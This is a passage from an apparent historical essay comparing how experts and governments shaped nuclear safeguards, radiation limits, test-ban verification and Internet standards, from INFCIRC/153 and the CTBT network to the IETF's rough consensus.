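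Baruch's changes made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse, but the consultants' original draft would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and the draft already included foreign ownership of Soviet mines. Moscow also saw the draft as an American proposal, however sound its physics, because all five consultants worked for the US government.

### A smaller promise

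President Eisenhower asked for much less in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. He proposed an agency that would hold nuclear material contributed by the powers and help other countries use it peacefully. No country would have to give up its mines or reactors. Eight governments worked on an American draft of the IAEA Statute. Twelve, now including the Soviet Union and India, revised it in Washington early in 1956, and 81 states approved it that October. The agency opened in 1957.

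Under the IAEA Statute, the agency could inspect only what it had supplied or what states asked it to inspect. Within those limits, the Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", but it also requires the agency to act "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States." Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic programme, complained during the talks that even these limited inspections were unfair, since inspectors would visit countries that needed help and leave alone those that did not.

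Exporting countries had already gained some practical knowledge by sending their own inspectors to check that buyers used reactors and fuel as promised. They later added bookkeeping and laboratory samples. The IAEA took over many of these arrangements. Carlson and colleagues describe its first case, JRR-3, a Japanese research reactor that ran on Canadian uranium. The agency's staff wrote makeshift procedures for it in 1959 and used the experience to draft general ones. The Board of Governors, the group of member states that runs the agency between its annual conferences, approved these in January 1961, and the IAEA published them as information circular INFCIRC/26.

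INFCIRC/26 covered reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat. Inspectors looked for fuel removed from the reactor without a record, which they could check by counting the fuel, and for undeclared uranium that the operator might have placed in or around the core to make plutonium. The successor to INFCIRC/26, INFCIRC/66, appeared in 1965 and covered larger reactors. Annexes added reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, in 1966 and fuel factories in 1968.

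These safeguards applied item by item, so a state could lawfully run an uninspected reactor next to an inspected one. INFCIRC/66 agreements banned "any military purpose". India exposed a weakness in that wording in 1974, when it used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor to set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive. The agency then changed the wording to rule out nuclear explosives of every kind.

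### Article III leaves the content open

Ireland raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958, and governments began negotiating a treaty in the mid-1960s. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with Article III, on controls, left blank. The members of Euratom, the European Community's atomic agency, already had their own inspectors and did not want a second set, but the Soviet Union would not accept Western Europeans inspecting one another.

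The compromise of 1968 required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. It did not specify how often inspectors could come, which rooms they could enter or how much missing material should raise an alarm, leaving those matters to "an agreement to be negotiated and concluded" with the IAEA. The treaty added only the general guidance that inspectors should follow the flow of material at "certain strategic points" and should not hamper a country's economic development.

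The commitment in the Non-Proliferation Treaty was state-first, but earlier technical work influenced the text. Article III refers to preventing the diversion of nuclear energy, yet applies safeguards only to nuclear material. Carlson and colleagues think the drafters chose the narrower term because the IAEA's existing system could verify it. If so, governments could make such a broad promise in 1968 partly because inspectors had spent nearly a decade counting fuel.

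### The Safeguards Committee

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970. In April the IAEA's board set up a committee, open to every member state, to decide what the new safeguards agreements should contain. The committee elected Kurt Waldheim, who had recently been Austria's foreign minister, as chairman. It met 82 times between June 1970 and March 1971, usually with 40 to 50 governments attending.

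Many of its members understood reactors very well, but they had instructions from home. In 1971 the IAEA's magazine published the recollections of five members. Werner Ungerer was a West German diplomat, and Peter Kelly worked for the British trade department. Igor Morokhov and Myron Kratzer came from the Soviet and American atomic energy authorities, and Ryukichi Imai came from a Japanese power company.

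*Safeguards* (Ungerer, 1971) describes three camps of states. Countries that had ratified the treaty and had little nuclear industry wanted a quick result, and some would have kept the existing system. Countries with large nuclear industries had signed but would not ratify until they had seen the inspection rules. In this second camp, states outside Euratom demanded treatment as good as Euratom members would get. The third camp, mostly non-signatories, mainly wanted to avoid paying. The states that had not ratified had the most bargaining power, because a treaty without West Germany and Japan would have missed much of its purpose.

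The result was INFCIRC/153, the model for what the IAEA calls comprehensive safeguards agreements. It placed several limits on inspectors:

- On routine visits they normally see only agreed strategic points, not the whole plant.
- Each class of facility has a ceiling on inspection time.
- A state can refuse an individual inspector.
- The agency may ask only for the minimum of information it needs, and must keep commercial secrets.
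- The state keeps the accounts, and the agency verifies them with its own measurements.
- Full safeguards begin after mining and the first processing of ore, which spares countries that only dig up uranium.

Some of these safeguards provisions also had technical merit. Kratzer explains strategic points as the places where inspectors can most easily measure, contain or watch nuclear material, so an engineer might have chosen them anyway. Using national accounts also spared the agency costs it could not afford. The right to refuse an inspector is harder to justify on technical grounds.

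The ceilings on inspection time look mathematical. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the yearly maximum is

30 × √E inspector-days,

where E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms" (for plutonium, simply kilograms). A plant with 400 kg of plutonium may therefore get up to 600 inspector-days a year, while one with 1,600 kg may get 1,200. Four times the plutonium brings only twice the inspection, although a bomb needs the same amount from either plant. Imai wrote that the technical experts and the agency's staff had run short of time to agree on what some principles meant, and picked out the paragraphs on inspection frequency as ones that longer discussion might have changed.

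These concessions persuaded countries that could have built a bomb to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany ratified it in 1975 and Japan in 1976. Ungerer thought some countries might never have ratified it if the committee had failed.

### Eight kilograms in a month

INFCIRC/153 defines the purpose of inspection as the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but it does not give a number for either term. Inspectors cannot plan visits without those numbers, so in the 1970s the IAEA turned to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, whose experts are appointed by the agency's director general. The group's guidance led to the working values.

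The significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg. This is the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear weapon, allowing for losses in manufacture. It differs from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction in a given arrangement. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

The timeliness goal depends on how quickly a state could turn stolen material into bomb parts, on the pessimistic assumption that it has a secret workshop ready. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, which the state would first have to extract. The agency's safeguards glossary estimates that converting plutonium metal takes only 7 to 10 days, so inspectors who met the one-month goal could still discover a theft after the parts had been made. The one-month figure is partly a compromise, because more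 frequent visits would cost more and disrupt operators more.

Whether inspectors can detect a loss of 8 kg depends on the plant. In an ordinary power reactor, the plutonium sits inside fuel assemblies that inspectors can count and seal. In a reprocessing plant it is dissolved in liquid, and they rely on a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The material balance is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the balance has a standard error of 1% of that, or 80 kg. For a theft to be detected 95% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate, it must be about 3.3 times the standard error, which is about 260 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Detecting a theft of 8 kg, one significant quantity, at the same rates would require a standard error of about 2.4 kg, or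 0.03% of throughput.

Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that a year's accounts at the largest reprocessing plants could not reveal the loss of one significant quantity (8 kg of plutonium). Expert groups accepted this limit and recommended additional measures. Cameras, seals and more frequent measurements help, but they do not make the annual balance precise enough to detect a loss that small.

Others say 8 kg is too high. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled designer could make a small nuclear explosive with about 1 kg, and urged the IAEA to cut its figure to 1 kg. The IAEA has kept the 8 kg figure. A much lower one would be hard to meet at many plants and would require more inspectors, so member states have had reasons besides physics to keep the current figure.

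INFCIRC/153 covers diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so the agency's inspectors do not have to find the weapons workshop, which would be impossible. The board can act if material is missing and the state cannot explain it.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. Inspectors regularly visited the declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the accounts in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA far wider powers in Iraq, and its inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq had been enriching uranium with electromagnets, a Manhattan Project method that most specialists considered obsolete and few export controls covered.

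Iraq had hidden little in its accounts of declared material and had built most of its nuclear programme outside them. The IAEA had foreseen this possibility in the 1970s. According to Carlson and colleagues, it thought inspectors would have nothing to detect if a secret programme never touched declared material, and it expected governments to pass on anything their intelligence services found. Wider inspections also faced political objections. One contemporary text dismissed the idea of "inspectors roaming around in sovereign States" as universally unacceptable.

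But the experts share the blame with the politicians of 1970. INFCIRC/153 gave the agency a right and a duty to ensure that safeguards covered *all* material. It also allowed special inspections, even at undeclared places, after consultation with the state. The agency had never used that power to look for a hidden plant. The belief that such a plant would give inspectors nothing to detect was a technical judgement, and it soon proved too pessimistic.

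In 1992, laboratory analysis of samples from North Korea showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA had detected the false declaration but could not force North Korea to admit inspectors to the sites.

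### Programme 93+2 and the Additional Protocol

In 1993 the agency began a review called Programme 93+2, so named because the staff meant to finish in two years, before the 1995 NPT conference. This time experts went first. The staff and the standing advisory group proposed measures and tested several in countries that volunteered. The most important was environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and a laboratory checks the cloth for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants shed such particles, which are very hard to remove completely.

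The staff then sorted the measures by legal authority. The board let the agency adopt those that existing agreements allowed. The rest needed new consent, and a committee of governments spent about a year turning the staff's draft into the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which the board approved in May 1997. The governments could debate methods that had already worked in the field. The 1970 committee had such methods for checking bookkeeping but not for finding hidden plants.

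A state that accepts the protocol must tell the agency much more, including about its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment (NTI, 2021). It must also give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. Inspectors can go beyond the strategic points, normally with 24 hours' notice, but sometimes with only two hours' notice when they are already on the site. States can still shield commercially sensitive equipment from view.

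The protocol is voluntary. On 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The 47 without one included Argentina, Brazil and Egypt, which all have significant nuclear programmes or plans. All five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers have protocols, but theirs differ a good deal from the model.

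The IAEA says it can give credible assurance that a country has no undeclared nuclear material only where both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol are in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Even then, the assurance takes time. In June 2026, the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, noted that the IAEA had reached that broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had accepted both.

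Experts continue to adjust the working numbers. The IAEA now analyses each country's possible routes to a bomb and estimates how long each would take. It gives the most attention to routes of two years or less. Specialists from 13 states and the European Commission helped it define a model secret plant with standard processing times, so that analysts would not each invent their own. The IAEA says it had applied the refined method to 45 states by mid-2025, with little effect on the total number of inspections. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, almost 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals.

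### Iran

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974 but has applied the Additional Protocol only intermittently. According to a 2025 IAEA report, Iran signed the protocol in December 2003, applied it voluntarily until February 2006, applied it again from January 2016 under the nuclear deal with the major powers, and stopped in February 2021. The United States had abandoned the deal in 2018. Because Iran never brought the protocol into force, it could stop applying it without leaving any treaty.

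Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Before the attacks, IAEA inspectors could say almost to the kilogram how much highly enriched uranium Iran had declared. They have not returned to any of the bombed sites. Renewed fighting stopped all inspections in the country in February 2026. In June 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board that inspectors had just returned to the Bushehr power reactor, but that the agency had been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium for almost a year.

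The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235. If Iran's whole stock of highly enriched uranium is at 60% enrichment, the highest level it is known to have produced in quantity, the stock contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency's timeliness goal for detecting diversion of such material is one month, but by December 2026 nobody had verified the stock for nearly 18 months.

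Hopes that inspections would resume rose briefly in the summer of 2026, after a 14-point memorandum on ending the war was signed in June (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). But Grossi told the board in November that Bushehr, which the attacks had not damaged, was still the only place inspected in the latest quarter, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The agency has also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. The agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

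The United States, Britain, France and Germany say there is no technical obstacle to inspections. Iran's nuclear chief refuses them for a political reason. *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, reports that he rules out inspections under threat or attack while the IAEA refuses to condemn the strikes. Better instruments would not settle that dispute. Satellites can show damaged roofs and tunnel entrances, but they cannot measure what is underneath. Because Iran remains a member of the NPT, a count of treaty members would not show that inspectors have lost access.

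### Radiation protection took another route

Limits on radiation exposure have a different history. Early radiologists suffered burns and cancers from their own equipment, and in 1928 their international congress in Stockholm set up a small committee to recommend protective measures. The committee became the International Commission on Radiological Protection in 1950. The commission chooses its own members and takes no instructions from governments. It has no inspectors and cannot make its recommendations binding.

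Governments nevertheless copy its advice into law. In 1990, after new studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had raised estimates of cancer risk, the commission lowered its recommended limit for workers from 50 millisieverts a year, a measure of dose weighted for biological harm, to 20 a year averaged over five years. The IAEA and other international bodies put the new limit into their safety standards, and in 1996 the European Union adopted a directive that required its members to enact it by 2000. The Euratom treaty gave the EU the power to do this, but no treaty had set the limit itself. A labour convention of 1960 requires its members to set limits in the light of current knowledge but gives no figures.

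The experts on radiation doses had a problem that was easier to solve one country at a time than the one facing safeguards experts. They were not obviously better experts, and the IAEA is active in both fields. A government that lowers its dose limit protects its own workers whatever its neighbours do, so it does not need to inspect them, but a government that gives up nuclear weapons wants to know that its rivals have done the same.

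Nobody has to follow the commission's advice, so it also spreads unevenly. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its rules in 1991, a few months after the new recommendation, it kept the limit for workers at 50 millisieverts a year.

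## The nuclear test ban

Instruments in other countries can record the waves from a nuclear explosion, so checking a test ban depends less on the host country's permission than IAEA inspections do. The size of the smallest explosion those instruments can detect has been in dispute since 1958. In 1996 governments adopted a complete ban, along with a monitoring network that scientists had been designing for twenty years. The network works well, but the treaty has never entered into force.

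### The Conference of Experts, 1958

In 1957 both superpowers said they were interested in a test ban, but President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a control system before any political talks. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected a delaying tactic and replied that technical experts could not solve a political problem. Eisenhower then described technical studies as "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect." Richards and Zavales (1996) explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the Soviets took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether one was feasible. The Soviets therefore understood the process as state-first and the Americans understood it as expert-first, and the two governments never resolved the disagreement.

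The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Their governments had asked them how to detect violations of a possible agreement to suspend tests. Americans, Britons, French and Canadians formed one team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate delegations. The physicist James Fisk led the Americans, who brought only three junior observers from the State Department. The geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included a senior diplomat.

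Underground tests were the hardest to identify. The experts had records of only one fully contained underground explosion, the American test Rainier of September 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tonnes of TNT). To tell such a test from an earthquake, they relied on "first motion", the direction in which the ground first moves when the wave arrives. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground should rise first at every station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should drop first at some stations. The method works only if several stations clearly record the start of the wave, and the Western experts wanted at least five.

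This requirement determined the size of the network. The Western side calculated that a network for explosions down to one kiloton would need about 650 stations worldwide, while the Soviets proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who headed the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten ships. The conference adopted it and claimed that the network would identify at least 90% of underground events equivalent to five kilotons or more. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA released in 1993, the Western team proposed the higher threshold after the two sides failed to agree on a network for one kiloton. The five-kiloton threshold was therefore partly a negotiated compromise, although the conference was supposed to be purely technical.

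The experts expected 20 to 100 events a year above the threshold to remain unidentified, and inspectors would have to visit the sites of those events. The Soviets accepted the principle of inspection and 15 to 20 control posts on their territory. The conference did not settle whether a country could veto a particular inspection.

### New data and a national split

Diplomats began negotiating on 31 October 1958. The United States had just carried out Hardtack II, a series of tests in Nevada that included several underground explosions. In January 1959 its chief delegate told the Soviets that the new records made detection look much harder. American seismologists now thought they had overestimated the strength of Rainier's signal. If a given explosion makes a weaker signal, it resembles smaller earthquakes, and small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. Richards and Zavales compare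 the American figures with what seismologists found later:

| | 1958 conference | US revision, 1959 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield above which the network identifies 90% of events | 5 kilotons | about 20 kilotons | |
| Earthquakes a year that look like a 5-kiloton test | 20–100 | 700–3,000, of which 100–500 in the USSR and China | about zero in the USSR and China |
| Earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more | | about 20,000 | about 7,500 |
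| Smallest magnitude that a dense network detects reliably | | 4–4.5 | 3–3.5 |

Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, raised a second problem. He calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, a trick called decoupling, might weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. A US panel chaired by Lloyd Berkner thought a cheat could probably reduce a bomb's apparent yield about tenfold.

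Scientists from both sides met again in November and December 1959 to examine the Hardtack II data. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, used the verbatim records to show how they derived opposite conclusions from the same explosions. The Americans fitted one line to the relation between magnitude *M* and yield *Y* in kilotons, and the Soviets fitted another:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
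- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For a one-kiloton test, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.2. The Americans therefore expected 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong as such a test, and the Soviets expected 3,000. The formulas agree at about 45 kilotons, so the delegations disagreed most about the small explosions that were hardest to police. The formulas differed partly because the Soviets excluded readings from stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 km away, where seismic waves arrive weakly, while the Americans insisted on using every reading.

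Barth found that each scientist's position matched his nationality, but saw no sign that the US government had told its scientists to disagree. Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a ban, helped present the decoupling theory even though it strengthened the case against one. Honest scientists could disagree because the data were thin and each side worried about a different mistake. The Americans feared missing a Soviet test, while the Soviets feared losing the 1958 agreement and having to admit more foreigners.

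Later research showed that the American revision was far too pessimistic and that first motion, the method behind the 1958 network, is very unreliable, because background noise often hides the start of the wave. In the 1960s seismologists replaced it with a comparison between surface waves and waves that travel through the deep Earth. When an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong deep waves, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times stronger. The dispute helped to pay for this discovery, since it led the US Department of Defense to raise government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold. Nobody built the 1958 network, but Richards and Zavales estimate that it would have picked up signals about ten times weaker than the United States required in 1963. The experts were therefore right about feasibility, even though they relied on an unreliable method.

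### The partial ban of 1963

After the 1959 meetings, the diplomats tried to negotiate despite the uncertainty. In 1960 the United States proposed to leave smaller underground tests out of the ban and to make about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union later offered three. Both sides had stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later. By early 1963 President Kennedy was asking for eight to ten inspections and Khrushchev was offering two or three.

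In July 1963, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty had five short articles and no verification system, because each country could watch for such tests with its own instruments. Underground testing continued at about one explosion a week for thirty years.

The Hardtack II figures gave opponents of a full ban a powerful argument, but they probably did not decide the outcome alone. The US Defense Department and Atomic Energy Commission had opposed a test ban before the figures existed, and the dispute over vetoing inspections also predated them. By 1963 Kennedy also doubted that the Senate would approve a comprehensive treaty. These obstacles remained after the science improved. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, yet full multilateral negotiations on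 a comprehensive ban did not begin until 1994.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

In July 1973 seismologists met at the Geneva disarmament conference, as they had from time to time since 1958. Two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, became convinced that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. Sweden proposed a permanent group, and on 22 July 1976 the conference created the Group of Scientific Experts.

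According to *The GSE Story* (Console 2025), a history by one of the group's members, the group was to specify a global network of seismic stations, the links for sending their data, the centres that would locate and identify events, and the cost of the whole system. Its mandate did not cover whether governments should ban tests or how many inspections they should allow. Scientists from both Cold War blocs and from neutral and non-aligned countries took part, and Chinese experts had joined by 1986. The group chose its own leaders and kept its mandates for years at a time, and national institutes supplied much of the labour and equipment.

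It ran three large trials:

| Trial | What countries exchanged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Short reports of each signal's time and strength, mostly over weather-service circuits | Countries could pool routine data, but the group went on to share full recordings |
| 1991 | Reports and full recordings over fast links, with centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia | Sharing full recordings worked; the next design had one centre instead of four |
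| 1995–2000 | Continuous data to one prototype centre in Arlington | More than 50 countries took part, and the centre published a reviewed list of events every day |

The scientists practised mainly on natural earthquakes, so they could argue about data formats and doubtful readings when nobody was accusing anyone of cheating. The delegations of 1959, by contrast, had argued over data that could affect a treaty their governments were negotiating.

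Because the third trial overlapped with the treaty talks, negotiators could see a prototype running while they wrote the text. The trial's plan had 58 primary and 93 auxiliary seismic stations, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 provides for 50 and 120. Negotiators modelled three further networks on the seismic one, to detect sound waves in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and airborne radioactive material. The Arlington centre passed its software to the treaty's permanent data centre in Vienna, and many of the group's members went to work for the new organisation or joined national delegations to it.

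The policy brief *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) credits the group with keeping the idea of a comprehensive ban alive when there was little political support for one. That is plausible, but governments may also have liked the group because it let them appear active without negotiating. The group had existed for more than seventeen years when the talks opened, and by then the Cold War was over and Russia and the United States had stopped testing. The scientists' preparation better explains how negotiators completed such a detailed verification system in under three years than why governments wanted a treaty.

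### What the network detects

The International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities when complete, including 16 laboratories. Kazakhstan's national data centre, KNDC, reports that 307 are already certified. The CTBTO runs the system, which can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026). That is a tenth of the threshold claimed in 1958. The system detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, from 2006 to 2017.

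CTBTO (2026) reports that states have tested nuclear weapons on only ten occasions since the treaty opened for signature, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades. India and Pakistan account for four of these occasions, all in May 1998. The monitoring network does not fully explain this restraint, because the five older nuclear powers had already collected data from hundreds of tests and could maintain their weapons without more.

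The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but scientists designed its monitoring network to detect tests of roughly a kiloton. On-site inspections were meant to help with doubtful cases, but they cannot take place until the treaty is in force. The treaty settles the veto question of 1958 by allowing an inspection if at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council vote for it.

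### The 44-state rule

The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Britain, China and Russia wanted a rule that would bind India, Pakistan and Israel, which had nuclear programmes outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India objected to this pressure and to the lack of a timetable for disarmament, and blocked consensus in Geneva in August 1996. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote in September. The rule allowed any of the 44 states, including India, to keep the treaty from taking effect.

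By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, but nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. The ninth state, Russia, ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the position of the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999. NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that helps to monitor the ban, says Russia's withdrawal has affected the bodies that govern the verification system.

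In late 2025 President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the department does not test nuclear weapons, and that officials' later statements left unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Russia also threatened to resume testing.

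### The dispute over Lop Nur

In February 2026 US officials accused China of setting off a secret nuclear explosion near its old test site at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. They put its magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (Piotrowski, 2026) reports the American claim that China hid the blast by decoupling, the method Latter described in 1959. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published a denial by the Chinese ambassador in Vienna.

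The network had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. Floyd (2026) said they were far below the 500-tonne level, too small for these data alone to establish their cause with confidence. A formula derived from larger Soviet tests in Kazakhstan, *M* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, gives a rough idea of the scale. Magnitude 2.75 would correspond to about 5 tonnes of TNT without decoupling, or about 50 tonnes if a cavity had reduced the apparent yield tenfold. The formula is unreliable for such small explosions, and it cannot show whether the event was nuclear.

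More sensitive instruments would help a little. In September 2026 the US nuclear security agency (NNSA, 2026) set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small tests. But only people on the site could settle some of these cases. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) recommends that the nuclear powers agree on voluntary measures at their test sites before the treaty takes effect, an idea that the association and other groups first proposed in 2005. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Visits could help resolve the accusation only if they included Lop Nur, and even there an inspector would be looking for traces of a very small explosion from more than six years earlier.

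## Internet standards and Internet policy

Standards for connecting computers take effect when enough people install software that follows them. They do not need ratification, which the test-ban treaty still lacks. In the 1970s and 1980s, two groups of engineers worked on such standards. One drafted Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) in formal committees of national delegations, with the backing of most industrial governments. The other, funded by the US military, wrote TCP/IP, the protocols (rules for exchanging data) on which the Internet runs. TCP/IP won almost completely. Because both groups faced the same technical problem in the same years, comparing them avoids much of the selection problem that affects other cases.

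### Two ways to connect computers

Both groups used packet switching, in which a computer cuts a message into small blocks, the network sends each block separately, and the receiving computer reassembles them. The engineers disagreed about how much the network should do. In a virtual circuit, the network first sets up a path between two computers and keeps track of it, much as a telephone exchange does. With datagrams, each block carries a full address and travels on its own, and the computers at either end deal with blocks that arrive late or not at all. IBM and the European telephone monopolies preferred virtual circuits, which suited their existing businesses.

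Researchers first sought an international standard. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) describes a working group that American, British and French researchers formed in 1972, chaired by Vint Cerf. By 1975 they had agreed on a protocol and submitted it to the CCITT, the telephone standards committee of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency whose members are governments. The telephone engineers who dominated the committee rejected it as too risky and untested. Cerf resigned as chairman and joined ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where he and Bob Kahn developed TCP/IP with a small community of contractors.

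Many of the others regrouped at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental association, where representatives of the British computer industry proposed a new committee in 1977. They wanted open standards partly so that smaller firms could compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies. The committee's chairman, Charles Bachman, split the work into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as e-mail at the top, so that separate groups could write separate standards. Each text then had to pass through four stages:

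1. working draft;
2. draft proposed international standard;
3. draft international standard;
4. international standard.

Dozens of delegates from ten countries came to the first full meeting in 1978. According to Russell, all of them had market interests to protect, and delegates from the same country often disagreed. Bachman's committee later allied with the CCITT's engineers, but they could not choose between datagrams and virtual circuits, so they included both as options. This kept the alliance together but hurt customers, because two products could both follow OSI and still be unable to exchange data.

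TCP/IP's designers had a much easier political task. In *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, Crocker (2026) quotes Andrew Sullivan, who notes in summarizing Russell's argument that the Internet's innovators had to satisfy only one customer, the US Defense Department. Russell (2014) is blunter in a chapter title, *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design*.

The contest is therefore a poor example of experts beating states. Engineers wrote both sets of standards. The researchers' 1975 proposal came closest to a pure expert-first process at the international level, and it failed at the first official body it reached. Similar ideas succeeded once a single government paid for them and the designers no longer needed anyone else's approval.

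### How the IETF makes a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has maintained TCP/IP and many related protocols since 1986. It has participants rather than members, and anybody can join a working group's mailing list. A participant posts a draft, the working group argues about it, and the group's chair judges whether there is rough consensus. A steering group can then approve the text as a Proposed Standard.

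The IETF's best-known motto comes from a 1992 talk by David Clark, who rejected "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code." Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that rough consensus depends on whether the group has answered the objections, not on how many people support a proposal. Two of his examples show how far this is from majority rule:

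- **A hundred for, five against.** A few participants warn that a protocol will congest the network, and nobody replies. A hundred people then say the document is ready. There is no consensus, because the objection is still unanswered.
- **Five for, a hundred against.** A small group of experts considers one member's alternative algorithm and rejects it for stated reasons. The member recruits a hundred colleagues, some from sales and marketing, who support it but cannot add an argument. The chair may still declare rough consensus.

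At meetings, a chair sometimes asks people to hum for or against a proposal. The hum helps show where to start the discussion without implying a vote count. The method relies heavily on the chair's technical judgement, so participants can appeal. Resnick admits that practice had drifted, with some chairs treating hums as votes and some groups accepting one flawed proposal in exchange for another.

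"Running code" means that working software should count for more than a theoretical design. Housley, Crocker and Burger (2011), in *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels*, require at least two independent implementations that work together, in widespread use, before a protocol can become a full Internet Standard. But they report that the vast majority of specifications never get beyond the first level, Proposed Standard. Salz and Bradner (2026), in *The Internet Standards Process*, a draft restatement of the rules, confirm that this level usually requires no implementation. *Process Document Anachronisms*, another IETF draft from 2026, repeats the old observation that the Internet runs on Proposed Standards. In practice, much of the testing therefore happens after publication, when companies and network operators decide whether to use a protocol.

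| | OSI | TCP/IP |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters | National delegations and telephone engineers | ARPA's contractors, later open IETF groups |
| Disagreements | Often both options went into the text | The group must answer technical objections |
| Price of the text | ISO sold paper copies | Free |
| State support | Purchasing rules | Research money and control of the first network |

### Why TCP/IP won

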